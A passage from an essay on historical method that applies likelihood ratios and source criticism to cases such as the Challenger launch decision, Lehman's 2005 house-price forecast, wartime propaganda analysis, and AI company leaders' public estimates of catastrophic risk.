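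But the same article also supports Miles. The Warsaw Pact declared a joint military alert on 23 October 1962, the day after Kennedy's speech. When Soviet leaders thought war might be close, they told their allies, because the allied armies would have had to fight. If Soviet leaders had expected a nuclear attack in November 1983, the allied archives should contain a record of a similar alert. None has come to light, and that is much more informative than the lack of a memo expressing fear.

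Failing to find a record of fear is weaker evidence that leaders were unafraid when many of the files are closed. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a historian starts with a 50 percent estimate that the leaders feared an imminent attack. If they did, say there was a 90 percent chance that somebody recorded it, an 80 percent chance that the record survives, a 25 percent chance that it is in an open file and an 80 percent chance that a researcher would find it there. The chance of finding the record would then be about 14 percent. Finding nothing is almost as likely if the leaders were afraid as if they were not, so the historian's estimate should fall only to about 46 percent. If all the files were open, the same failed search would lower it to about 30 percent.

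These inputs are guesses, and the real values depend on the kind of record. The chance that a defence minister wrote down his fears might be small even in a year of panic. But an order to disperse missiles or load bombers has to go to hundreds of people, and somebody logs it. Historians would therefore learn more from the General Staff's operations logs for the second week of November 1983 than from another thousand pages from Prague.

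## Weighing several sources against one another

The estimate about the Soviet archives used one piece of evidence, a search that found nothing. Historians usually have several conflicting sources and must decide how much each should change their view. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, set out a procedure based on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability from evidence. They wrote it for political scientists who study single cases, but it also suits questions about what one person believed.

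The historian first lists rival hypotheses and gives each a prior, which is how probable it seemed before looking at the sources. The next step is to ask how probable each source would be if each hypothesis were true. Dividing one of these probabilities by another gives a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Then

odds after seeing the source = odds before × likelihood ratio.

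With several sources, the historian multiplies the ratios together.

### Three hypotheses about Ruth Calder

Fairfield and Charman want explanations compared with specific rivals, because a hypothesis like "she was not afraid" covers very different states of mind. Their example is a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is fairly likely to be there if a bitter former spouse killed the victim and framed the suspect, but unlikely if a stranger did it. Nobody can say how likely it is if the hypothesis is only that "someone else" did it.

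Calder may have feared a slide, she may have considered the danger and dismissed it, or she may have had no settled view. Suppose a historian has not found her notebook but has two other sources from that March. In the board's minutes she asks for money to survey the slope, and in a letter to her sister she writes that the hillside is perfectly safe. The historian gives the three hypotheses equal priors and makes these hypothetical estimates:

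| Calder's view | Chance she asks for a survey | Chance she writes the letter | Product | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feared a slide | 30% | 10% | 3.0% | 32% |
| Dismissed the danger | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 21% |
| Had no settled view | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 47% |

Each figure in the last column is the product divided by the sum of all three products. Fear is the most probable, at 60 percent, if the historian uses only the minutes. Once the historian adds the letter, Calder more likely had no settled view, since someone who hasn't made up her mind might well do both things. A historian who had considered only fear and dismissal would have concluded, at odds of 3 to 2, that she was afraid.

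The historian knows that Calder told her sister the hillside was safe, but not whether she believed it. Fairfield and Charman recommend always including the source in the statement of the evidence, because how far to trust a source depends on which hypothesis is true. They imagine a president's adviser who says that the president's public appeals persuaded Congress to pass a pension reform. The adviser has little reason to say anything else if this is true, but he also has a strong reason to say it if the president's chief of staff bribed the legislators.

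### The objection that the numbers are invented

The historian has no basis in the minutes or the letter for writing 30 percent instead of 20. Fairfield and Charman largely concede this. In physics, a theory and a description of the instrument determine the probability of each reading, but social scientists have no clear procedure for turning an interview into a number. A historian who gives a range instead of a single figure must still guess its endpoints. The method is also laborious. Their worked example, on a Chilean tax reform, took an appendix longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three other cases.

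They reply that the numbers are most useful for finding out why two scholars disagree. The scholars may have started from different priors, or they may disagree about a witness's motives or how much one document adds to another. An author can also report only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors, or repeat the calculation with different figures to see whether the conclusion changes. After other scholars questioned whether the method was worth the trouble, *Understanding Bayesianism* defended it again and was much more positive about what it could do.

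Calder's case shows that both sides have a point. If the historian doubles the chance that a frightened Calder would have written the letter, from 10 to 20 percent, fear becomes the most probable hypothesis, at 48 percent. The table therefore can't settle whether she was afraid, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on how readily she would have hidden fear from her sister. The historian can look for evidence of that in her other letters.

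### One alarmed memo in a large archive

The effect of selection is easier to calculate, and the conclusion depends less on the exact figures. Suppose that one document in 1,000 expresses alarm if a company's leaders were afraid, and one in 10,000 if they were not. Someone finds a memo expressing alarm in the company's archive of 50,000 documents.

If a fraction *p* of documents is alarmed and the archive holds *n* of them, the chance that it contains at least one alarmed memo is

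1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the leaders were afraid, the probability of finding at least one such record among 50,000 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1. If they were not, it is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.007, so the historian learns almost nothing from the discovery about whether the leaders were afraid.

Now suppose the historian reads a random sample of 5,000 documents and finds five alarmed ones. The average number in such a sample would be five if the leaders were afraid, and half of one if they were not. The likelihood ratio is

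(0.001 / 0.0001)⁵ × (0.999 / 0.9999)⁴⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 1,100.

Each alarmed document multiplies the odds that the leaders were afraid by ten. Each calm one lowers those odds very slightly, and all 4,995 together lower them by a factor of about 90. With only one alarmed memo, the sample would have favoured the view that the leaders were not afraid, by about 9 to 1.

The same five memos would be much weaker evidence if a lawyer had searched the whole archive for exhibits. Even if the leaders were not afraid, the archive would have a 56 percent chance of containing at least five documents expressing alarm. If the lawyer always found and exhibited five when they existed, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8.

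The figure of 1,100 is correct only if the documents are independent, meaning that finding one alarmed memo doesn't make the next more likely to be alarmed. Real memos often belong to the same exchange. Suppose the archive consists of files of five documents each, and that in any file either all five are alarmed or none is. A sample of 5,000 documents is then equivalent to a sample of 1,000 files. If one file is alarmed, the historian still has five alarmed memos, but the ratio falls to 10 × (0.999 / 0.9999)⁹⁹⁹, or about 4.

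### A diary and a memoir

Suppose a historian has a minister's diary entry that expresses fear of a war and a memoir in which he says he was afraid. The historian judges that the minister would be four times as likely to write the entry if he was afraid as if he was not. If the minister might have rewritten the entry later, as Riezler may have done with his July pages, the ratio should be lower. The ratio for the memoir is only 1.2, because after a narrow escape even a minister who had felt no fear might remember being afraid, or say he was to improve the story.

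If the two sources are independent, their combined ratio is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. A historian who thinks fear is as likely as not starts from odds of 1 to 1, and one who gives it a 10 percent chance starts from odds of 1 to 9.

| Evidence | Prior of 50% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Diary alone | 80% | 31% |
| Diary and an independent memoir | 83% | 35% |
| Diary and a memoir that drew on it | 80% | 31% |

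After reading both sources, the two historians still disagree, but both think it more likely than before that the minister was afraid. If he consulted the diary while writing the memoir, and would have copied the entry whatever he had really felt, the memoir adds no evidence beyond the diary and its likelihood ratio falls to 1.

Ignoring the copying makes little difference here because the memoir was weak evidence to begin with. With two sources that each had a ratio of 4, the more sceptical historian would reach 64 percent if they were independent, but only 31 percent if one had copied the other. The error grows with each copy counted as independent. A historian who gave a ratio of 2 to each of five retellings of Kennedy's odds and multiplied them would get 32 to 1, but all five probably go back to Sorensen, so the combined ratio should be only 2 to 1.

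Sources can also depend on each other without any obvious copying. In interviews for the Chilean study, a former president and a finance ministry official gave similar explanations of why the opposition had accepted the reform. Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as one piece of evidence because, whichever explanation was true, they expected the president and finance ministry officials to have talked a great deal and to share similar views of why the opposition had accepted it.

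Fairfield and Charman also recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, on a logarithmic scale like the one for loudness. The weight is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which gives the diary entry 6 decibels and the memoir 0.8. The statistician I. J. Good thought one decibel was about the smallest difference in belief that people can reliably judge, so the memoir is hardly worth arguing over. Fairfield and Charman treat about 30 decibels as decisive, and the five alarmed memos from the random sample just reach that level.

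### What NASA's managers believed about Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised the evening before against launching in the cold. A presidential commission accused NASA managers of breaking rules, and most people came to believe that the managers had knowingly taken the risk to keep to their schedule.

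The sociologist Diane Vaughan also began by suspecting misconduct. Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, reports that she changed her mind about halfway through a year at Oxford, while reading transcripts of the commission's hearings. She found that actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published nearly thirty years later, says she discovered this when she went to the National Archives. Both are retrospective accounts of her own past belief, and they agree that she had expected to find wrongdoing. She may have changed her mind in stages or, like John Dean, attached a real memory to a different occasion.

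Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes a collection of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors, including over 9,000 pages of depositions. Vaughan told Davies that she read the documents before interviewing NASA staff because she expected hindsight to distort what they said. A researcher whose conclusion contradicts her starting view is less likely to have seen only what she hoped to see, although overturning an official verdict also brings a scholar more attention than confirming it.

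She used them to follow decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. On most flights the boosters came back undamaged. When damage did appear, engineers first treated it as an increased risk, then looked for a local cause, fixed it and calculated how much damage the joint could tolerate. They then classed the joint as an "acceptable risk", and the next flights usually showed no damage. Because the damage grew gradually, engineers and managers came to accept more of it over time. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

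On the eve of the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them and challenged the engineers harshly. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. People at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites had been expecting NASA to stop the launch. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing, so even a complete recording of the call would not have revealed that fear.

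After the accident, two investigators plotted temperature against booster damage for every launch and found a clear connection. The engineers had the same data but had never drawn that chart. If they had drawn it and hidden it, the case that they knowingly did wrong would be much stronger.

Vaughan's finding that managers followed the rules is good evidence against a cover-up, because people hiding a known danger would probably have had to break some rule about reporting it. It is much weaker evidence of how likely they thought an accident was. A manager could follow every procedure while privately putting the chance of losing the shuttle at one in 100. "Acceptable risk" was an official classification that a shuttle part needed before NASA could launch, so it records that people accepted a risk without giving its probability. The evidence of what the engineers expected that night presumably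 comes from what they said afterwards, so hindsight or a wish to avoid blame may have distorted it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems, objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power. Richard Feynman, a physicist who sat on the commission, supports Perrow's view with his account in a lecture (1987) that a Thiokol manager named Lund changed his mind about the launch after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his "engineering hat". Vaughan agrees that pressure to launch mattered, but argues that it affected engineers and managers alike and shaped their judgement before they consciously weighed anything. The "management hat" remark shows that somebody put pressure on Lund, but not whether he stopped believing the launch was dangerous or only stopped saying so.

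### The gap between engineers' and managers' estimates

Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At one in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

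He also collected estimates for the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure on a flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

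The engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne's estimate was at least a hundred times lower than the independent engineer's and only ten times higher than management's. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines well, but they also had an interest in defending their product.

In his lecture, Feynman described asking three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that engine failure would end a flight, each separately so that they couldn't copy one another. The engineers all put it at about one in 200 (his report gives one in 300). The manager, Lovingood, wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was "100 percent" confident, then "minus epsilon", a tiny amount that he finally put at one in 100,000.

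From his answers, Lovingood seems more likely to have had no settled estimate than to have sincerely believed in one in 100,000. NASA officials had already given that figure to Louis Ullian, a safety officer who had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosives so that controllers could destroy it if it headed for a city. Ullian had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about one in 25, and put the danger from the shuttle at around one in 100. The officials replied that the shuttle was too safe to need explosives. If Lovingood was repeating their figure, his answers and theirs are little more than one source, and the officials had been using the figure to win an argument.

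Feynman offered two explanations of management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they were badly out of touch with their engineers. A NASA document from February 1985 suggests a possibility between the two. It stated that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether that meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. Whoever wrote the document may have mistaken a requirement for an estimate.

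Feynman also checked whether the commission had found lax standards in the boosters only because it knew the boosters had failed. He examined two parts of the shuttle that had not caused the accident, the engines and the flight-control software. He found that standards for the engines had gradually relaxed in the same way, but that the software had been checked rigorously throughout. This supports Vaughan's account, since hindsight about the boosters could not have produced the pattern in the engines.

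Feynman's evidence is less favourable to Vaughan's claim that engineers and managers came to share one view of the risk. He mentions letters in which engineers wrote "HELP!" and "This is a RED ALERT!" Some engineers were clearly very worried, but the letters don't show how common the alarm was, because an archive put together to explain the accident would be likely to contain any such letters. An engineer could write a letter like that and still approve the next flight. The two accounts also concern partly different people, because Vaughan mainly studied the group that worked on the boosters, and Feynman's extreme figures came from higher up or from people who worked on the engines. Together the accounts make it unlikely that the people who approved the launch expected to lose the shuttle, but they don't show that any manager firmly believed the odds were one in 100,000.

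### Lehman's odds of a fall in house prices

People seldom write down the odds of a disaster beforehand. Analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers did so in August 2005, three years before the bank collapsed in the financial crisis. Their report concerned securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, reprint the analysts' forecast of losses on a pool of such loans:

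| Scenario for US house prices | Probability | Loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year ("pessimistic") | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year ("meltdown") | 5% | 17.1% |

Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 6 percent. The analysts noted that the meltdown scenario would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated securities. House prices then fell further than in that scenario, and by 2012 the forecast loss on similar loans was about 22 percent.

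The table shows that Lehman's analysts knew what a fall in prices would do but thought a fall unlikely. Without it, their prediction of a 17 percent loss could suggest that they saw the crisis coming. An economist writing at Econlib (2013) found it bewildering that the analysts had correctly answered the hard question of what falling prices would do to the loans, but not the easy one of whether prices could go on rising.

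We can be less sure that the analysts believed the probabilities they printed. Their employer dealt in these securities, so even an analyst who expected a crash would have had a reason to print a low figure. The 5 percent is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, though someone trying to hide the danger would probably have left out the meltdown.

What people in the industry did with their own money is better evidence. Foote and colleagues point out that executives of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, were major investors in two of its hedge funds that lost enormous sums on subprime securities in 2007. They also cite research finding that managers who worked on mortgage securities were no less likely than other people to buy houses at the peak. Both findings would be surprising if insiders had privately expected a crash. The banks' losses, including $8.2 billion at Lehman by June 2008,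 are weaker evidence of what individuals believed, because an employee can collect a bonus years before the bank loses the money.

Analysts at JPMorgan also seem to have been sincerely optimistic. From December 2006 to September 2007, the titles of their reports repeatedly described house prices as stabilising or near the bottom. The title of their November 2007 report began with "UGLY!" They were evidently willing to publish bad news once they saw it, although by then they could hardly have hidden it.

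Lehman's table records the view of two analysts. It doesn't show what the bank's chief executive thought or whether he read it. It also doesn't show what chance the analysts would have given to the crash that happened, because the five probabilities add up to 100 percent and leave nothing for a fall worse than the meltdown scenario.

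## Inferring private belief from public statements

Unlike Lehman's analysts, who published their odds, most leaders who talk about a danger in public give none. They also choose their words for an audience of voters, investors, rivals or enemies. Speeches and interviews may still be all a historian has if nobody has obtained the leaders' papers. This was largely true of the heads of AI companies until documents began to come out in lawsuits.

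### Nazi broadcasts and captured German records

During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission monitored German radio and tried to infer what Nazi leaders expected and planned. Alexander George, one of its analysts, later checked the unit's inferences against captured German documents, particularly Goebbels's diaries. His book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) found that 81 percent of the inferences were accurate, according to *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), a CIA memo on the history of this work.

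The analysts reasoned backwards from the broadcasts. They assumed that events shaped the leaders' estimates and expectations, that these shaped policy, and that the policy gave the propagandists a goal, which they chose techniques and words to achieve. So an analyst who noticed a new theme on the radio asked what the propagandists hoped to gain from it, and then which policy, expectation or event would explain that goal. Several explanations usually fitted, and the analyst chose between them by looking up how German radio propagandists had behaved before.

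Harold Graves, who organised the monitoring service, explained this kind of inference to Congress in 1944 with the example of a boy who has been in a fight. When his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair, and they know at once that he lost. Similarly, when German radio dwelt on enemy atrocities, the war might be going badly for Germany. The CIA memo points out that the congressmen would not necessarily have drawn the second inference, because they knew less about German radio than about small boys. They would have needed to see earlier cases of atrocity stories accompanying defeats.

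American analysts later read Chinese statements in this way. In 1971 China issued its 496th "serious warning" about American planes in its airspace. It had not retaliated after any of the previous 495, so an analyst could safely expect nothing to happen. But in December 1978, Chinese warnings to Vietnam contained threats that, according to the analysts' files, China had last made in 1962, when it invaded India. Chinese troops entered Vietnam two months later.

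*Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, the CIA's review of the book, describes how British analysts inferred from Goebbels's promise of retaliation against Britain that Germany had some sort of new weapon. They assumed that he would not deliberately mislead the German public about an increase in Germany's power. They also assumed that he would not make the promise more than about three months before Germany could keep it, which told them roughly when Nazi leaders expected to retaliate. That estimate of what the leaders expected in 1943 could be right even though the first V-1 flying bombs did not hit England until June 1944.

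The Americans did less well on the V-weapons, and they also missed signs that the Nazis were worried about an Allied landing in North Africa in 1942. The British analysts knew what to watch for, but nobody had told the Americans to look for such signs, and they kept searching for German views about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. As with Bloch's flints, the evidence was of little use to people asking a different question. George also recognised that a government planning a surprise may decide not to prepare its own public for it, so the broadcasts might contain no clue. This seriously limits attempts to forecast an opponent's next move, a problem George had taken up earlier in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1955).

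The 81 percent probably overstates the method's accuracy a little. George was grading his own unit's work, and he could score only the inferences that the German records confirmed or refuted. Goebbels's diary is an imperfect check, since he expected the public to read it one day. The percentage also gives easy and hard inferences equal weight. Still, analysts with no access to the people they were studying would hardly have done so well with an uninformative method.

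Broadcasts from a dictatorship are in some ways easier to interpret than the remarks of a chief executive. The Nazi leadership controlled German radio, so a change of theme usually meant that someone had ordered it. An executive may sound gloomier on one podcast than on an earlier one just because the interviewer was different.

### Kennedy and Saddam Hussein in public and in private

Political scientists have also compared what leaders said in public with what they said in private. Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared Kennedy's well-known public statements with newly released records. He used the Verbs in Context System, which sorts the verbs in a text by whether they describe friendly or hostile actions, and by whether the speaker or somebody else performs them. The balance of friendly and hostile verbs gives a rough measure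 of how hostile the speaker thinks the political world is and how readily he would choose conflict himself.

Marfleet found evidence of Kennedy's "initial private belligerence". Nobody could have learned of it from his speeches at the time, because he said nothing in public about the missiles for six days. When he cut short a trip to Chicago on 20 October to return to his advisers, his press secretary told reporters he had a cold.

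Jonathan Renshon's *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009), which also used Kennedy as its test case, found more support for using public speech as a guide to a leader's general outlook. The two results are compatible, because years of speeches may reveal a leader's general view of his enemies even if he hides what he thinks during one week of crisis.

Saddam Hussein recorded his own meetings because he wanted a record of what his ministers had promised, and he did not expect outsiders to hear it. These recordings allow a larger comparison of public and private statements. His public and private words fell on the same side of the average for world leaders in 13 of 16 comparisons, which measured how hostile he thought others were, how hostile he was himself, how far he thought he could control events, and how complex his thinking was. The comparisons overlap, since four cover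 all subjects and the other twelve cover the United States, Iran and Israel separately. Saddam was also so hostile that almost any sample of his speech would have shown it.

The differences between Saddam's public and private statements are more useful for studying beliefs about risk. He used words like "possibly" and "approximately" more in private, and words like "absolutely" and "certainly" more in public. He also described the United States as more hostile in public than in private. Although his speeches gave a fair idea of whom he regarded as enemies, they were a poor guide to how sure he was. These measures describe his outlook, and none would show whether he put the chance of an American invasion at 5 percent or 50 percent.

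Governments face the same problem when they read each other's threats. The usual argument is that public threats are more credible because backing down in front of a large audience harms a leader, while private words carry little consequence. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) tests this on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963. It finds that events did more than any message to change White House views of Soviet resolve, and that private messages were more precise than public ones. These findings show what convinced American officials, who may have been wrong about the Soviets.

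### Four checks on a public statement

A historian can check a public statement against what the speaker said to other audiences and at other times. The historian can also ask what the speaker could lose by making the statement, and what someone with the opposite belief would have said in the same position.

Suppose Ruth Calder told a village meeting that the hillside was stable, and the same week told her insurer that it needed watching. The insurer could refuse to pay if she hid a known danger, so she had a reason to be more candid with the insurer. But a historian should check whether she was answering the same question both times, since the villagers may have asked about that winter and the insurer about the next twenty years.

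The dates of statements help most when the speaker's interests changed between them. If Calder warned about the slope before she joined the water company, she could not have been trying to get a bigger maintenance budget. A warning she first gave the month before the budget meeting deserves more suspicion. But the early warning doesn't show what she believed later, because she might have changed her mind after seeing the surveys.

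A statement is risky for the speaker if the audience can punish them for it. Goebbels's promise of retaliation was risky because Germans would have noticed if no weapon appeared. The speaker must have recognised the risk, as Langlois and Seignobos saw when they discussed Charles IX's boast about the massacre.

The last check matters most. It is an informal version of the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely someone is to make a statement if they hold a belief with how likely they are to make it if they don't. Nearly every company head says that safety is a priority, whether they think their product is harmless or are terrified of it, so the statement is very weak evidence of what they believe.

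It also matters whose words they are. Hans Speier, who headed the wartime unit's German section, made his analysts separate broadcasts by the authority behind them. For a company, that means distinguishing an essay by the chief executive from a press release by the communications staff. Speier later studied how people convey hidden meanings, including by silence. But a reader determined to find hidden fear can find it both in a warning and in the absence of one, and the method then can't test whether the fear exists.

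### What AI leaders said before they ran AI companies

On 2 August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". This was sixteen months before he helped found OpenAI, in December 2015. He had invested in the AI company DeepMind, though he said he did so to keep an eye on the field. He also ran Tesla, which was about to sell cars with driver-assistance software and had little to gain from public fear of intelligent machines.

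Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also wrote in the post that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He was ranking dangers partly by how bad they would be, and he gave no odds. The quotation therefore doesn't show that he thought extinction likely, though people often use it as if it did.

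In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a researcher at Google. The paper described how AI systems might cause accidents. He and his co-authors set aside more extreme scenarios because they thought discussing them could become too speculative. The paper is therefore weak evidence of what he then thought about catastrophe, though it is good evidence that he took AI accidents seriously before he had a company to promote.

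Demis Hassabis is harder to study in this way because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before many people were asking for his opinions. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders secured a promise of an ethics board. Google might have refused, so the request is better evidence of their private beliefs than a remark in an interview, though they may have wanted the board to address dangers short of catastrophe.

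These early statements are not independent of one another. Altman also recommended Bostrom's book, and he thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts of his two posts on the subject. As evidence that AI is dangerous, the views of three people who had read the same book would count for little more than the view of one. The overlap matters less for judging what each man believed, because people can sincerely hold a belief they got from a book. Still, some of them may have been repeating what clever people around them were saying.

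Altman could have had other motives even without a company. Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman alleged that Altman had exploited Musk's fears about AI to win his support. As a plaintiff, Musk had good reason to describe Altman as a manipulator. But a historian should still ask whether Altman wrote his posts with a wealthy reader in mind, because they appeared a few months before he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk.

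Musk and Altman were talking about the danger of AI before they had any AI to sell, so the simplest cynical account, that AI executives invented the danger to sell their product, is wrong for at least those two.

### Odds and near-odds since 2023

Some of these leaders have since given numerical estimates of the risk. Amodei gave a range on Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023 and a single figure at an Axios event in September 2025. Musk gave his estimate to the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025. Hassabis declined to give one when speaking to the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025.

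| Speaker | Date | Event | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | 10 to 25% |
| Musk | February 2025 | "Annihilation" | 20% |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)" | "Non-zero" and probably not negligible |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

Amodei's second figure is at the top of his earlier range, but this doesn't show that he had become more worried. The second figure was for things going "really, really badly", which may cover more than a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Musk may have taken his figure partly from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, since he had said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton on 10 or 20 percent. Hassabis told Fridman that a number would imply a precision that nobody has. His answer may be evasive, but it may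 also be the most accurate description of a belief in the table.

None of the figures comes with a stated assumption about how companies and governments will behave. Like the estimate in Calder's letter, Amodei's 25 percent may be an average over different scenarios, such as a race between companies and a slowdown imposed by governments. If so, he probably thought the risk in a race was higher than 25 percent.

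The figures also don't show how much of the danger the executive attributes to his own company. Amodei has argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that it is better to have cautious developers at the front. Someone who believes that can put the risk at 25 percent and think that closing his company would raise it. Although this reasoning is convenient for an executive, it means that a high estimate is not an admission of knowingly making the world more dangerous.

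### Whether the warnings serve the companies

A warning could benefit the company that issues it in at least three ways. It could attract researchers who want to work where people take safety seriously. It could impress investors, who may infer that a product that might end civilisation must be powerful. And it could bring regulation that established companies can afford to comply with but new ones can't.

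Musk's conduct in March 2023 fits the self-interested reading well. He signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model. He had founded his own AI company, xAI, that month, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. He may have believed what the letter said, but someone who thought AI was quite safe and wanted to slow OpenAI down could also have signed it. His 2014 warning is much better evidence of sincerity.

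Musk's remarks at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025 are harder to explain as salesmanship. He said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Few people who thought their product safe would say this while introducing it. But Musk enjoys provoking people and has seldom suffered much for it, so the remark did him less harm than it would have done Hassabis, whose employer must reassure shareholders and advertisers.

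Amodei, too, sacrifices less by giving warnings than it might appear, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and its customers and staff expect its chief executive to talk about danger. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he explained that he usually dwelt on risks partly because AI executives who talk about the benefits can sound like propagandists. This candid explanation also shows he knew that warnings could make him more believable. His long essay of January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about dangers, including AI systems with harmful goals and people using AI to seize power. It is detailed evidence of which dangers he has thought about, but weaker evidence of how worried he is, since either a worried man or a skilful promoter of Anthropic might have written it.

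In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Signing together was less commercially risky, because customers could not punish one of their companies by switching to another whose head had kept quiet. The statement also gave no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50 percent.

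Executives also have reasons to understate the danger. Customers may avoid a frightening product, insurers may refuse to cover it, and governments may ban it. After an accident, lawyers would use old warnings against them in court. Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* is much more cheerful than his 2015 posts, though it still lists making AI do what people want as a problem to solve. He may have become less afraid after ten years of working with the technology, but he also had much more to lose by sounding afraid. The essay alone isn't enough to tell which explains the change in tone. A historian who discounts the warnings because Altman had a company has to discount the reassurance for the same reason.

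In Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. An executive who saw no serious danger would have had little reason to agree. But nobody expected that condition to be met soon, so the answer committed him to very little.

All four men probably do sincerely believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Musk and Altman said so before they had an AI company, and all four have kept saying similar things, sometimes in places where it didn't obviously help them. Their exact numbers deserve much less trust, and so do their views about regulation, which have the most direct effect on their profits.

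### Testimony to Congress

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, told the senators that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman should tell them what was. Altman then said he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world".

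Altman's 2015 post was plainly not about jobs. If he had wanted to frighten senators into regulating, this was the time to talk about extinction, and he didn't. That counts somewhat against the idea that his warnings were a lobbying tactic. But Blumenthal had offered him an easier subject, and he may simply have taken it. Two weeks later he signed the statement about extinction.

The oath adds little here, because "significant harm" is vague enough to cover almost any opinion. The tobacco executives had at least answered a yes-or-no question under oath.

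At the same hearing, Altman recommended a government agency that would license the most capable AI systems. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's, and Altman called the idea disastrous. His position had clearly moved in a direction that suited OpenAI, though Cruz's wording invited the answer. But he could have changed his mind about licensing and still thought AI just as dangerous, for instance if he had come to fear that China would get ahead.

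Amodei was more specific in July 2023, when he testified to senators that there was a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would help many more people carry out large biological attacks. A forecast with a deadline puts the forecaster's reputation at risk, because anyone can check it later. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help. The safeguards cost money and annoyed some users, which suggests that the company took the danger seriously, though they also suited its reputation for caution.

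### Anthropic's securities filing

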